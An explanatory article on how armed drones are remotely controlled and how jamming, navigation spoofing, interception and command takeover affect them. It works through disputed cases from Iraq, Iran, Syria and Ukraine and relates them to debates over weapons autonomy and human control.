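# Command link spoofing and human control over autonomous weapons

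## How an armed drone is controlled from a distance

Command link spoofing means sending a remotely operated weapon false radio commands that it accepts as its operator's. An enemy can also attack the radio link between weapon and operator by drowning out the operator's signal with noise (jamming), reading the signal without changing it (interception) or making the weapon follow commands from someone else (takeover).

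A military drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board. An armed one carries missiles or bombs, or carries explosives and flies into its target. The operator has to do by radio what a pilot in a cockpit does by looking out and moving the controls. *Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that drones suffer more from jamming than crewed aircraft do because nobody on board can take the controls by hand.

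A remotely controlled armed drone uses three kinds of signal. The command link carries orders from the operator to the drone. The return link carries video and status data from the drone to the operator. Satellite navigation signals, from GPS, Galileo and similar systems, let the drone work out its position. They are separate from the command link, and the drone only receives them.

### One strike, signal by signal

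The MQ-9 Reaper, an American propeller aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, is one example of an armed drone controlled from a distance. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) lists a basic crew of two people on the ground, a pilot and a sensor operator who runs the cameras and weapons.

In the 2020 arrangement, a crew at the airfield handled take-off from a ground station with a clear line of sight to the aircraft. General Atomics' *Predator B MQ 9 Reaper datasheet* lists a C-band radio link for line-of-sight control. All three signals are in use from the start. The command link carries the pilot's control inputs up to the aircraft, and the return link brings down the camera picture and the engine and fuel readings. A receiver on board works out the aircraft's position from the navigation satellites, and the crew see that position on their map only because the return link sends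 it to them.

Once the aircraft was airborne, a second crew in the continental United States took control over a separate Ku-band satellite link. This link carried the same kinds of orders and video over a much longer path. Most such satellites have been in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, so an order travels at least 72,000 kilometres and takes about a quarter of a second to arrive. The video showing its effect takes another quarter of a second to return. The half-second delay is tolerable in cruise but makes the aircraft awkward to control just above a runway, which is the usual explanation for having a local crew.

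The local crew is now being phased out. The U.S. Air Force's newer fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), describes a crew in the United States commanding the entire mission over the long-distance link. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* adds that the aircraft can take off and land automatically, without a line-of-sight ground station, and that one operator can control up to three Reapers. Takeoff and landing have moved from people to the aircraft without any enemy involvement, and the change does not affect who chooses the targets.

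The return link matters most over the search area because it carries the daylight and infrared video. The crew watch this video to decide whether the vehicle or person in view is one they will attack. On a Reaper, people make this decision, which is called target selection. The command link meanwhile carries the small corrections that keep the camera and the aircraft where the crew want them.

If the crew choose a Hellfire missile, the sensor operator uses the command link to point a laser at the target, and the order to fire goes over the same link. The missile homes on the reflected laser light, so it needs neither radio orders nor satellite navigation in flight. The laser spot must stay on the target until impact, so the crew watch the target over the return link and correct the aim over the command link. They can also divert the missile after launch by moving the spot, which the missile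 follows. After impact, the return link shows them what they hit.

A GBU-38 bomb from the same aircraft instead steers to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation, with motion sensors as a back-up, so after release it relies heavily on GPS and no longer needs the crew's links. Smaller weapons have a shorter control chain. When a soldier flies an explosive quadcopter into a vehicle a few kilometres away, the command and return links run directly between the drone and the soldier's handset and goggles, often without any communications or navigation satellites.

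### Why a radio link can fail

A radio receiver picks up the wanted signal along with any other transmissions and natural noise that reach its antenna in the same frequency band. It can recover the message only if the wanted signal is strong enough compared with the rest.

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. At ten times the distance, a hundredth as much arrives. If an operator is ten kilometres from a drone and a stranger with an equally powerful transmitter and a similar antenna is one kilometre from it, the stranger's signal reaches the drone a hundred times stronger than the operator's. Satellite navigation is the extreme case, because GPS satellites orbit some 20,000 kilometres up and a receiver near the ground picks up roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

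The frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block them. As a rule of thumb, the distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. For a Reaper at its ceiling of 15,240 metres, that is about 500 kilometres over flat ground. The aircraft's range is 1,850 kilometres, so it needs a satellite link to be controlled at longer distances. For a small drone at 100 metres, the radio horizon is 41 kilometres away. A drone that drops behind a line of trees in the last seconds of an attack may lose contact with its operator even without enemy action.

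Finally, a drone's link shares the radio spectrum with phones, broadcasters, radars, and the radios and jammers of both armies, all transmitting at once. UNIDIR's *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* (2026), the summary of a technical briefing, describes the spectrum in recent conflicts as increasingly contested and congested. A link can therefore fail because of enemy action, a friendly jammer or crowding, and an operator looking at a frozen picture may have no way to tell which.

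The three signals can fail separately because they have different transmitters, different receivers and usually different frequencies. The command link's receiver is on the drone, while the return link's receiver is with the operator, who may be far from the fighting. Noise near the drone can therefore block the orders while the video keeps coming, and noise near the operator can block the video while the orders still get through. Video needs far more data than orders do, so a weakening connection often loses the video first.

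Satellite navigation signals come from transmitters independent of the operator. UNIDIR therefore lists jamming the operator's radio and jamming satellite navigation as separate countermeasures, and cites a 2019 assessment in which they were the two most common ways to stop a drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine likewise lists the Reaper's anti-jam GPS upgrade separately from its more robust data link.

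An operator may still be able to control a drone that has lost GPS, steering by landmarks in the video. A drone that no longer receives commands may still have a position fix accurate enough to fly a stored route home. Losing the commands is called lost link, and the drone's response, which somebody has to set in advance, is its fallback behaviour. Losing only the return link, which carries the video to the operator, is easier to overlook. The drone still receives orders, including the order to fire, but the people giving them cannot see what they are firing at.

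A signal that arrives intact may still have been forged or intercepted. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Authentication checks that a message came from an authorised sender and that nobody altered or replayed it. A message can have either protection without the other. An enemy can record an encrypted order and send it again later without being able to read it, and the drone will decrypt it correctly and carry it out unless something in the message marks it as old. An order can also be sent unencrypted with a code attached that only the operator's key could have produced, which lets anyone read the order but prevents others from forging one. Secrecy is usually the main concern for the video, and authentication for the orders.

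### Who selects the target

A weapon's autonomy, meaning how much it does without its operator, is separate from how well its links work. The most widely used terms for describing autonomy come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which also sets rules for designing, testing and approving weapons with autonomous functions. Its definitions are based on target selection, which the department defines as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

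A remotely operated platform is one "actively controlled by an operator who is not physically on the platform". The Reaper is an example. The term describes where the operator sits, so a remotely operated aircraft can perfectly well carry weapons with some autonomy of their own. (The laser-guided Hellfire is probably not one of them for the department's purposes. The directive exempts munitions that the operator guides manually, with laser guidance as one of its examples.)

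A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself onto the target in the last part of the attack (terminal guidance). The department also counts "fire and forget" missiles here, provided the tactics maximize the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, an analysis on the law and security policy site Just Security, gives an example. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles and then dives onto its target, had a human pilot for most of the flight but could pursue a target the pilot had selected even after the connection dropped.

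The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by its operator. Just Security describes the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and attack enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, as "arguably" autonomous. The classification is debatable, but the people who launch a Harpy choose only the type of target it will attack, and the Department of Defense states that a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks.

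The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than these definitions suggest, because it depends on a weapon's intended use and the tactics around it. The same hardware can fall on either side. Just Security describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets by themselves and could plausibly count as autonomous. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. In other cases, for example, a brigade might send a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, only for the tanks to scatter before the drones arrive twenty minutes after the sighting. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear under these definitions whether an operator has selected those targets.

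Outside the Pentagon, people more often speak of a loop, meaning the cycle from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it strikes unless a person watching stops it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can step in after activation. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A remote supervisor needs both the return link, to see what is happening, and the command link, to stop the weapon. If either link fails and the weapon carries on, nobody is on the loop any longer in practice.

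The official definitions may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline fell in early September. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that, by law, the defense committees of Congress must be told of any change within 30 days. As of early December 2026, no new text appears to be public.

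### From vulnerable links to human control

The worry that connects radio engineering to the ethics of weapons is an argument in three steps:

1. The links to remotely operated weapons are vulnerable.
2. So armed forces give the weapons more autonomy.
3. So human control over the use of force shrinks.

UNIDIR wrote in March 2026 that the development of lethal autonomous weapons "can be understood as one response to spectrum interference and communications vulnerability". An enemy can stop a weapon that needs a person's approval for each strike by cutting its communications link, but this is much less effective against a weapon that selects its own targets.

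However, each step can fail on its own. A link's vulnerability depends on its design, distance and terrain, so the first step holds much more for some weapons than for others. The second step is only one possible response to interference. UNIDIR's list of responses includes fibre-optic cable, which unspools behind the drone and replaces the radio link, and an army could also decide to accept the losses.

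The third step depends on which tasks the weapon takes over. In UNIDIR's primer, "autonomy" covers navigation and object recognition but expressly excludes the use of a lethal payload. A drone that can find its way home without GPS is more autonomous in that sense, but its operator keeps the same control over whom it attacks. The operator gives up some of that control if the drone picks out a vehicle for itself after the video feed is lost. Weapons like the Switchblade fall between these cases, because a person selects the target and the machine finishes the attack. They are the hard cases for what diplomats call meaningful human control, the contested standard for how far people must decide on, and answer for, each use of force.

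## Jamming, spoofing, interception and takeover, and the disputed cases

News reports tend to call any interference with a drone "hacking" or "hijacking", but the type of attack matters for the argument about autonomy. An army whose drones keep losing contact has a reason to let them act alone. If the drones instead accept the enemy's commands, the obvious fix is to secure the command link, and more autonomy is at best an indirect fix.

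### What each attack takes from the operator

Jamming cuts the link between operator and weapon, but it does not let the enemy read messages or send commands. *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026) describes a large system for jamming remotely controlled Shaheds, the long-range explosive drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The original Shahed flew a stored route and had no command link to jam. Remote control made it more flexible but gave defenders a link to attack.

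A jammed weapon's fallback behaviour determines what it does next. For *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian officer, call sign "Secret", whose unit fights Russian drones by radio. He says some drones fly on when his unit jams them, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit has learned to exploit this return and can keep a drone circling until its fuel runs out. An enemy who can only jam may therefore still gain some influence over where a drone goes.

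Spoofing satellite navigation makes a weapon miscalculate its position, though it still follows its operator's commands or its stored route. In May 2026 Lithuania accused Russia of pushing Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace in this way. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters that month, up from three at the start of 2025. One stray drone hit an oil depot in Latvia, though nobody in this account sent the drones false commands.

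Interception takes away secrecy. The weapon behaves normally throughout, so its operator may never find out.

In a takeover, the legitimate operator loses command of the weapon to an attacker. The attacker might spoof the command link or break into the control centre. In the second case, the link works normally but carries the attacker's orders.

Much of the confusion in public reports comes from the word "spoofing", which covers false positions as well as false orders. Either can change a drone's course, and the two may look alike from the ground. By sending a false position, an enemy can make a drone drop its bombs in the wrong place if it releases them at stored coordinates, but cannot order it to fire a missile or choose another target. For each case below, it helps to ask whether the weapon accepted an enemy order or only a false position.

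### The drone video in Iraq

The least disputed case is an interception. *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009), published in the Wall Street Journal in December 2009, reported that militants in Iraq were regularly using $26 software to record live video from American Predators, the smaller predecessors of the Reaper. Senior defence and intelligence officials told the newspaper that Iran backed the fighters and that the militants had exploited an unprotected link in some of the aircraft.

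*UAV video remains free to download* (2012), an article on the news site Military.com, reports that the military had known about the interceptions since 2008. American forces had found days' worth of drone video on militants' laptops. Officials confirmed the interceptions, so we don't have to infer what happened, as we do in the later cases.

HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* quotes an anonymous senior defence official who said there was no evidence that militants had jammed the drones' signals or taken control of the aircraft. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the known facts concern only the return link. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* objected at the time that words like "hack" and "breach" had led readers to imagine insurgents commandeering Predators and their missiles. The militants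 could see the buildings and roads that the Americans were watching, which gave them a chance to stay out of sight, but the crews kept full control of their aircraft.

*Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a post on Columbia University's computer science site, suggests that the military probably sent Predator video unencrypted for several reasons: encrypting video was difficult when engineers designed the aircraft, it cost money, and somebody would have had to manage the keys. Key management means getting the secret keys to everyone who should see the video and to nobody else. This is harder for video than for commands, because troops on the ground also want to watch the video, whereas only the aircraft needs to read its commands.

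In *Intercepting Predator Video*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier blamed the lack of encryption mostly on the National Security Agency's rules for handling keys, which dated from the Cold War. He thought the military had no chance of encrypting all its video by 2014 unless the agency accepted a lighter, less secure scheme.

The official statements about the repair are hard to reconcile. On the day the story broke, an unnamed defence official told reporters that the problem had been "taken care of", according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). That same month, officials said they would finish encrypting all the signals by 2014. *UAV video remains free to download* reports that the work was only 30 to 50 per cent done nearly three years later. *Majority of US drones still openly broadcasting secret video* likewise reports that more than half of the Predators and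 Reapers were sending unencrypted video, but both articles rely on the same Wired magazine report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The open-source investigators at Bellingcat later judged in *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* that encrypting the whole fleet likely took until 2014, but they did not explain how they arrived at the date. If the date is right, the fix took about six years from the discovery in Iraq, and far longer from the Bosnian war of the mid-1990s, when the military reportedly first learned that outsiders could pick up its drone video.

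Interception continues in the present war, and reports still exaggerate it. In July 2026 the Russian state news site Vesti published *Боец РФ внедрился в систему украинского БПЛА в режиме реального времени* (Теляшев, 2026), whose headline says that a soldier got into a Ukrainian drone's system in real time. The article quotes a war correspondent who calls the soldier an invisible "virtual passenger" seeing everything through the drone's eyes, which describes watching the video feed rather than controlling the drone. On the same front, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video from a Ukrainian attack drone that the Russian side reportedly intercepted and a Telegram channel then published.

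### Iran's capture of the RQ-170

In December 2011 Iranian television showed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed CIA stealth drone. Its left wing was dented and banners hid its underside, but it otherwise looked intact. Iran said it had captured the aircraft by electronic warfare, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

The most detailed version of Iran's story comes from a single anonymous engineer, quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, who said he was working on the captured aircraft. By his account, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which left it flying on autopilot. They then fed it false satellite navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base in Afghanistan. He said the altitudes of the two sites differed by a few metres, which damaged the drone's belly on landing. He also said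 his colleagues did this "without having to crack the remote-control signals and communications".

Some circumstances support him. The American officials who blamed a malfunction could not explain why the aircraft was in one piece. Schneier (2011) looked at the photographs and thought that the drone had neither crashed nor been hit. He wrote in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone* that the malfunction story "doesn't make a whole lot of sense". Three months before the capture, an Iranian general had told the Fars news agency that Iran could divert a GPS-guided missile. A former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told the Monitor that altering a drone's course through its GPS was "certainly possible", though not easy.

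The doubts about the engineer's claim are at least as credible as the claim itself. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, wrote in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011) that he did not believe the engineer. He cited an unnamed American official who called the Iranian claim "ludicrous". Neither gave a technical reason.

In The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011), the journalist David Cenciotti pointed out that the aircraft would have needed more than the right altitude to land. It would also have needed a suitable runway heading and an approach free of obstacles, at a place it had mistaken for somewhere else. He added that an RQ-170 that loses its link is supposed to circle until contact returns or the fuel runs out, not land by itself. If he is right, the drone would not have made the automatic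 landing on which the engineer's story depends.

Another problem with Iran's account is that the drone should have been using the US military's encrypted GPS signals. Daniel Shepard, Jahshan Bhatti and Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, who build GPS spoofing equipment for research, considered those signals incredibly difficult to fake and called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" in *Drone Hack* (2012). They also mention other experts' conjecture that the drone fell back on civilian GPS once it lost the military signals, which might make the claims plausible. Whether the RQ-170 had such a setting is not public.

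WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), for which Humphreys gave an interview, concluded that Iran's claim was not implausible, but that the feat would have been much harder than its boasting suggested. That seems about right, though later writers have not settled the matter. In 2019, Bellingcat still described it as a controversy whether Iran had brought the aircraft down at all.

Even if the engineer's account is entirely true, however, Iran forged no commands, as he says himself. In his account, the command link went silent, and the drone's fallback behaviour then made it depend entirely on satellite navigation while somebody was falsifying the navigation signals. The most famous "hijacking" of a military drone is therefore no evidence that a command link ever accepted a forged command. Schneier assumed that strong encryption protected the command channel and thought that a real mid-air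 takeover would have meant a serious design failure.

### The Texas demonstration

The RQ-170 affair left open whether anyone could steer a drone with false navigation signals. Humphreys and his students set out to answer this for aircraft that rely on unencrypted civilian GPS signals. The US Department of Homeland Security invited them to try it in June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

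Their target was a university-owned helicopter drone, about five feet long and weighing ten pounds, similar to those police forces use. It hovered some 60 feet above the desert, about 620 metres from the team's transmitter, while a safety pilot stood by. Shepard and colleagues report that between this test and an earlier trial on campus they achieved short-term control of the drone in three dimensions. In the last three runs they forced it sharply downward. University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) calls the test the first unequivocal demonstration that this kind of capture is technically feasible. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) give a longer academic account in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, published in the Journal of Field Robotics.

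The researchers wrote that steering a drone precisely with false signals is difficult, though making it crash is not. They also acknowledged the limits of their test, which the drone's owners were running with the aircraft hovering nearby and using only the civilian signals that anyone can receive.

The test is weak evidence about Iran, because the small helicopter used civilian GPS and the CIA aircraft was supposed to use the encrypted military signals. Captain Goward, a retired Coast Guard officer, overlooked this difference in a 2016 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. He argued that American officials had declared the Iranian feat impossible, and that a Texas professor had shown months later how it could work. Goward runs a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation, so he has a stake in the threat being taken seriously. The university was more careful in its own announcement,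 which said that the RQ-170 episode had "underscored — but not proven" the fear of spoofing.

The Texas team did not interfere with the command link either. A safety pilot was there to keep the drone from drifting out of control, which makes sense only if the drone still obeyed commands from its own side. Official descriptions made this unclear almost immediately. The UT Radionavigation Laboratory quotes a report by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, that describes the GPS signal as travelling from the ground control station to the drone. The operator's commands take that path, so a reader could easily conclude that the Texas team had forged them.

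### Russia's claim at Khmeimim

On the night of 5 January 2018, thirteen small drones carrying homemade bombs approached two Russian bases in Syria. Ten headed for the air base at Khmeimim and three for the naval facility at Tartus. According to a Russian defence ministry statement reported by The New Arab, air defences shot down seven of the drones, and electronic warfare units took control of the other six and forced them to land. The ministry said three of those six exploded when they hit the ground.

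Taken literally, that is a claim of takeover. The ministry's own briefing of 11 January makes it hard to take literally. In the text that RNT Foundation's *Russia “Missiles & EW Defeated Drone Swarm Attack”* (2019) reproduces, Major General Alexander Novikov says that the six drones "landed at assigned coordinates" through electronic warfare. But he also says that the drones flew automatically along routes that somebody had programmed in advance, and dropped their bombs the same way. He showed maps of the routes, which his specialists had read out of captured drones. A drone on a stored route is not waiting for orders, so there may have been no working command link to take over. (One of the thirteen did carry a video camera for correcting the attack, according to Novikov, so it may have had a radio link of some kind.)

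If interference brought the drones down at all, it more likely affected their satellite navigation. Jamming could have left them unable to navigate, and they might then have landed or crashed on their own. The claim that Russia chose where they came down is much stronger, because it would have required successful spoofing.

Nine months later, Russia's account changed. DW's *Russia says US helped drones target Russians* (2018) reports a speech in Beijing by Alexander Fomin, Russia's deputy defence minister. Fomin said the drones switched to manual control when they met Russian interference, and an American Poseidon patrol aircraft over the Mediterranean then steered them. He said Russian forces hacked six of them and landed them safely. This account includes a command link that Russia could have seized, but it is hard to reconcile with the pre-programmed routes in Novikov's briefing. The claim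 of safe landings also does not fit the three drones that exploded on landing.

Western reaction focused on the accusations of foreign help. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar*, an analysis by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, noted that the ministry's first January statement hinted at American assistance, and that in the second, after the Pentagon's denial, Novikov pointed to Ukraine as a possible source of the explosive. He gave no concrete evidence for his claim of outside help. When Fomin repeated the charge against the United States in October, the Pentagon did not immediately comment.

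A GPS receiver on the International Space Station provided independent evidence of interference at the base, repeatedly picking up a strong source on the Syrian coast. C4ADS (2019), a Washington research group, used the data to place the transmitter in the northwestern part of Khmeimim air base and described its activity as spoofing. Murrian, Narula and colleagues (2020), in *First results from three years of GNSS Interference Monitoring*, analysed the signals in more detail and also traced them to the air base, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 220 metres. But they found the false signals "ineffective at spoofing", because they lacked data that a receiver needs to work out a position, though they were potent for jamming.

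Humphreys assisted C4ADS and also co-wrote the 2020 paper, so the disagreement seems to come from a loose use of the word "spoofing" that closer analysis corrected, rather than from a dispute between rival camps. The measurements cannot show what happened on the night of the attack, because the detailed recordings date from March and May 2018. The receiver's routine data show that interference on the main civilian GPS frequency became much stronger in the first quarter of that year, which is equally consistent with a defence used against the drones in January and a reaction to the attack. Inside GNSS's *New Report Details GNSS Spoofing Including Denial-of-Service Attacks* adds that C4ADS found nothing to confirm that any of the ten or so sites it studied had deliberately targeted particular receivers.

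Russia very probably had strong jamming equipment at Khmeimim, and it may well have disrupted some of the drones. The only evidence that it controlled them comes from the ministry, which has given two incompatible accounts.

### Iran's claim of 2019

In February 2019, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, said on television that "seven, eight, or ten" American aircraft over Iraq and Syria had been "under our control". Iranian media also said that the Guards had penetrated American command centres, and published what they presented as video from a captured feed.

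Hajizadeh describes large-scale interception, possibly from inside an American network, although his claim at first sounds like takeover. In the translation in MEMRI's *IRGC Aerospace Commander Hajizadeh* (2019), he explains that his people would sit at their control centre and monitor the intelligence that the aircraft gathered, then boasts of thousands of hours of footage. He never says in the clip that Iran steered anything.

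The video shows a surveillance flight, a drone making a rough landing on open ground, and a damaged drone that an air strike then destroys. Press TV (2019), an Iranian state broadcaster, reported that, according to Hajizadeh, the drone had to make an emergency landing because of a problem in flight, and the Americans bombed it so that it would not fall into Iranian hands. Press TV did not report that Iran had forced the landing.

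Bellingcat checked the footage against satellite images and found much of it was probably genuine. The coordinates on the screen were for places around Haditha in western Iraq, and a fresh crater marked the spot where the drone had stood. A reader later narrowed the date to a week in July 2016, so the video was more than two years old when Iran released it. The aircraft was most likely a Gray Eagle, a US Army drone that crews usually control from within the region. Bellingcat thought the Gray Eagle's network might have had a weakness that Air Force and CIA drones lacked.

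Bellingcat found nothing in the video to support the claim of control. If the Guards had been able to command the drone, they could have crashed it far more destructively or tried to fly it to territory under Iranian control. This inference about what a sensible attacker would do is not proof, but it fits Hajizadeh's own explanation. Bellingcat could not establish how Iran got the footage, and left open the possibility that it came from an ally with whom the United States had shared it. The American-led coalition declined to comment, so there is no official denial.

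Hajizadeh later went further and said that Iran could deactivate, from thousands of kilometres away, a US surveillance drone of a type it had shot down. Analysts called this ridiculous, according to a news report that Small Wars Journal carried. Even if Iran could switch off a drone remotely, that would not show that it could fly one.

### Has a military command link accepted forged orders?

The closest case comes from Ukraine, in the interview with the officer called Secret. He told Laichter and Moroziuk that, besides jamming Russian drones, his unit has sent them false commands while pretending to be their operator. For a time, this made the drones disconnect from their real controllers and fall to the ground.

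If that is accurate, Russian drones obeyed an order from the enemy, which is takeover in the strict sense. The takeover was very limited, since the drones fell and he does not claim that his soldiers flew them or used them to attack anyone. The account is unconfirmed and comes from the attacker himself, whom the newspaper could identify only by call sign. The phrase "for a time" suggests that the Russians noticed the vulnerability and fixed it.

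None of these cases, from Iraq in 2008 to Ukraine in 2026, is a publicly confirmed takeover of a military weapon through its command link. Most of what the press has called spoofing concerns satellite navigation. A confirmed case may well exist elsewhere, and the lack of public confirmation is weak evidence that no takeover has happened. An army that can forge an enemy's orders has good reason to keep quiet, because the enemy will fix the fault once it finds out, and an army that has lost drones this way is unlikely to say so. Iran and Russia did announce successes, but perhaps because they lose nothing by boasting about an old or imaginary capability. Public claims are therefore a poor sample, since they probably include too many boasts and leave out successes that were kept secret.

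In the argument about autonomy, the claim that links are vulnerable therefore rests mainly on jamming. Designers still have to plan for the risk of forged orders, chiefly through authentication. Navigation spoofing can mislead even a weapon that flies a stored route without a command link. The Khmeimim drones flew this way, if Novikov described them correctly. Removing the command link protects a weapon from some attacks but may leave it more exposed to navigation spoofing, because no operator is watching who might notice that it has gone off course.

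| Attack | Signal affected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Command link, return link or satellite navigation | Strong: soldiers in Ukraine describe routine use, and Murrian and colleagues measured jamming of satellite navigation from orbit |
| Navigation spoofing | Satellite navigation | Strong for civilian GPS, after the test by Shepard and colleagues; disputed for the RQ-170 |
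| Interception | Return link | Confirmed: US officials acknowledged it in Iraq |
| Takeover by forged orders | Command link | Weak: one Ukrainian officer's unconfirmed account, in Laichter and Moroziuk |
| Takeover through a control centre | Command link, carrying orders from an intruder | Very weak: Iran claimed access in 2019, but Bellingcat found no support for control |

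## What jamming and spoofing have done in recent wars

The best-known figure for drone losses in Ukraine comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, which estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. That figure includes losses from crashes, gunfire and flat batteries as well as jamming, and it is out of date because the drone war was much smaller then. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews, Molloy puts Ukraine's average consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month.

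Many of those drones carry explosives into a target and never come back, so the number used up is a poor measure of interference. The share of flights that fail because of interference is more useful. Soldiers, engineers, officials and outside analysts have all provided information that helps estimate this share, but they measure different things. Most also speak of "electronic warfare", the military term for jamming, spoofing and eavesdropping, and rarely distinguish jammed drones from spoofed ones.

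### Small drones at the front

First-person-view (FPV) drones are small quadcopters that a pilot flies using video goggles, usually straight into the target. The most informative count of how they fail is in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), which covers a single Ukrainian team. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, collected the statistics while serving with the team as a volunteer in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025.

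On 43 per cent of flights the drone reached its target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. About 3 per cent failed because the team's own side switched on its jammers without warning, and at least another 3 per cent because of interference from another drone, friendly or hostile. If each failed flight is counted under only one cause, radio interference of all kinds accounts for about 37 per cent of flights and nearly two thirds of the failures. On a further tenth of flights the drone hit its target but the warhead did not go off. That leaves roughly a tenth for pilot error, trees, power lines and batteries that died in the air.

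These percentages cover only drones that took off. When Jajcay includes the missions his team turned down because of weather, faults or interference, the success rate drops to between 20 and 30 per cent, which implies that between 30 and 55 per cent of requested missions were never flown. Jamming grounded some of them, though he doesn't say how many, so 31 per cent probably understates jamming's effect on the team. But his commanders sometimes insisted on a flight when enemy jammers were almost certainly running, and more cautious commanders would have lost fewer drones.

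Jajcay does not say how many flights he counted or how the team told jamming from other signal loss. The team flew cheap drones with unencrypted analogue radios in one of the sectors of the front with the heaviest fighting, and he wrote the article to argue that FPV drones are overrated. His count is still better evidence than the official claims because he included successes as well as failures.

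Official claims are much higher. The Ukrainian 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) credits the corps' jammers with stopping "up to 95%" of enemy drones. The corps published it on the armed forces' annual day for electronic warfare specialists and praised their work. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days* relays a regiment's report that it had suppressed 646 FPV drones and 50 larger Molniya drones by electronic warfare. That is about 37 a day, but working out the success rate also requires the number of drones that got past the regiment. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* relays an older claim from the Russian side, made by a front-line counter-drone unit, that 90 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones missed their targets. The headline attributes all the misses to electronic warfare,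 but the article also mentions distance and hills that block the radio link.

None of these claims strictly contradicts Jajcay, since they concern other units, other months and in two cases the opposite army's drones. Drones can also fail at a very high rate and still be the main killer at the front. If an army launches 200,000 drones in a month and 90 per cent fail, 20,000 still arrive. A study by the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2026), which relies largely on interviews, attributes more than 70 per cent of front-line casualties in 2025 to drones.

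Jamming also disrupts the army that uses it. Jajcay's team sometimes had to wait hours while friendly jammers ran, and infantry with portable jammers switched them on whenever they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. When the Russians jammed, their own drones couldn't fly either. Ifri warns that jammers can collapse friendly networks, and that armies may have to coordinate them down to platoon level. Both armies therefore have a reason to switch their jammers off some of the time.

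### Why noise has mattered more than forged commands

Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes a January 2026 visit to a workshop where a Ukrainian strike unit assembles and tests its drones. The unit's control radios had held up remarkably well against Russian jamming. The radios hop between frequencies in a pattern that an enemy could in theory predict and imitate, but the Russians appeared far more effective at jamming with broadband noise than at systematic spoofing.

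To forge a command, an enemy has to know how a particular radio builds its messages, and also needs the key if the radio authenticates them. That knowledge goes out of date quickly. One of Molloy's interviewees described changes of hardware, software, circuit boards and frequencies within a single year of FPV use. Jamming works against any receiver on the same frequencies, whatever the format of its messages. The defender of a trench also gains little from taking control of the attacker's drone when making it miss is enough. An engineer at the workshop told Schwennesen that the Russians were trying to blind the pilot by filling the video picture with static, not to seize the drones.

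The video is the weak point partly because an analogue picture takes up a wide band and needs a fairly strong transmitter, which makes the signal easy to find and drown out. The pilot also depends on the picture to steer. The FPV drones in Jajcay's team had no compass, satellite navigation or motion sensors for finding their way, so the pilot relied on the video, knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's spoken directions.

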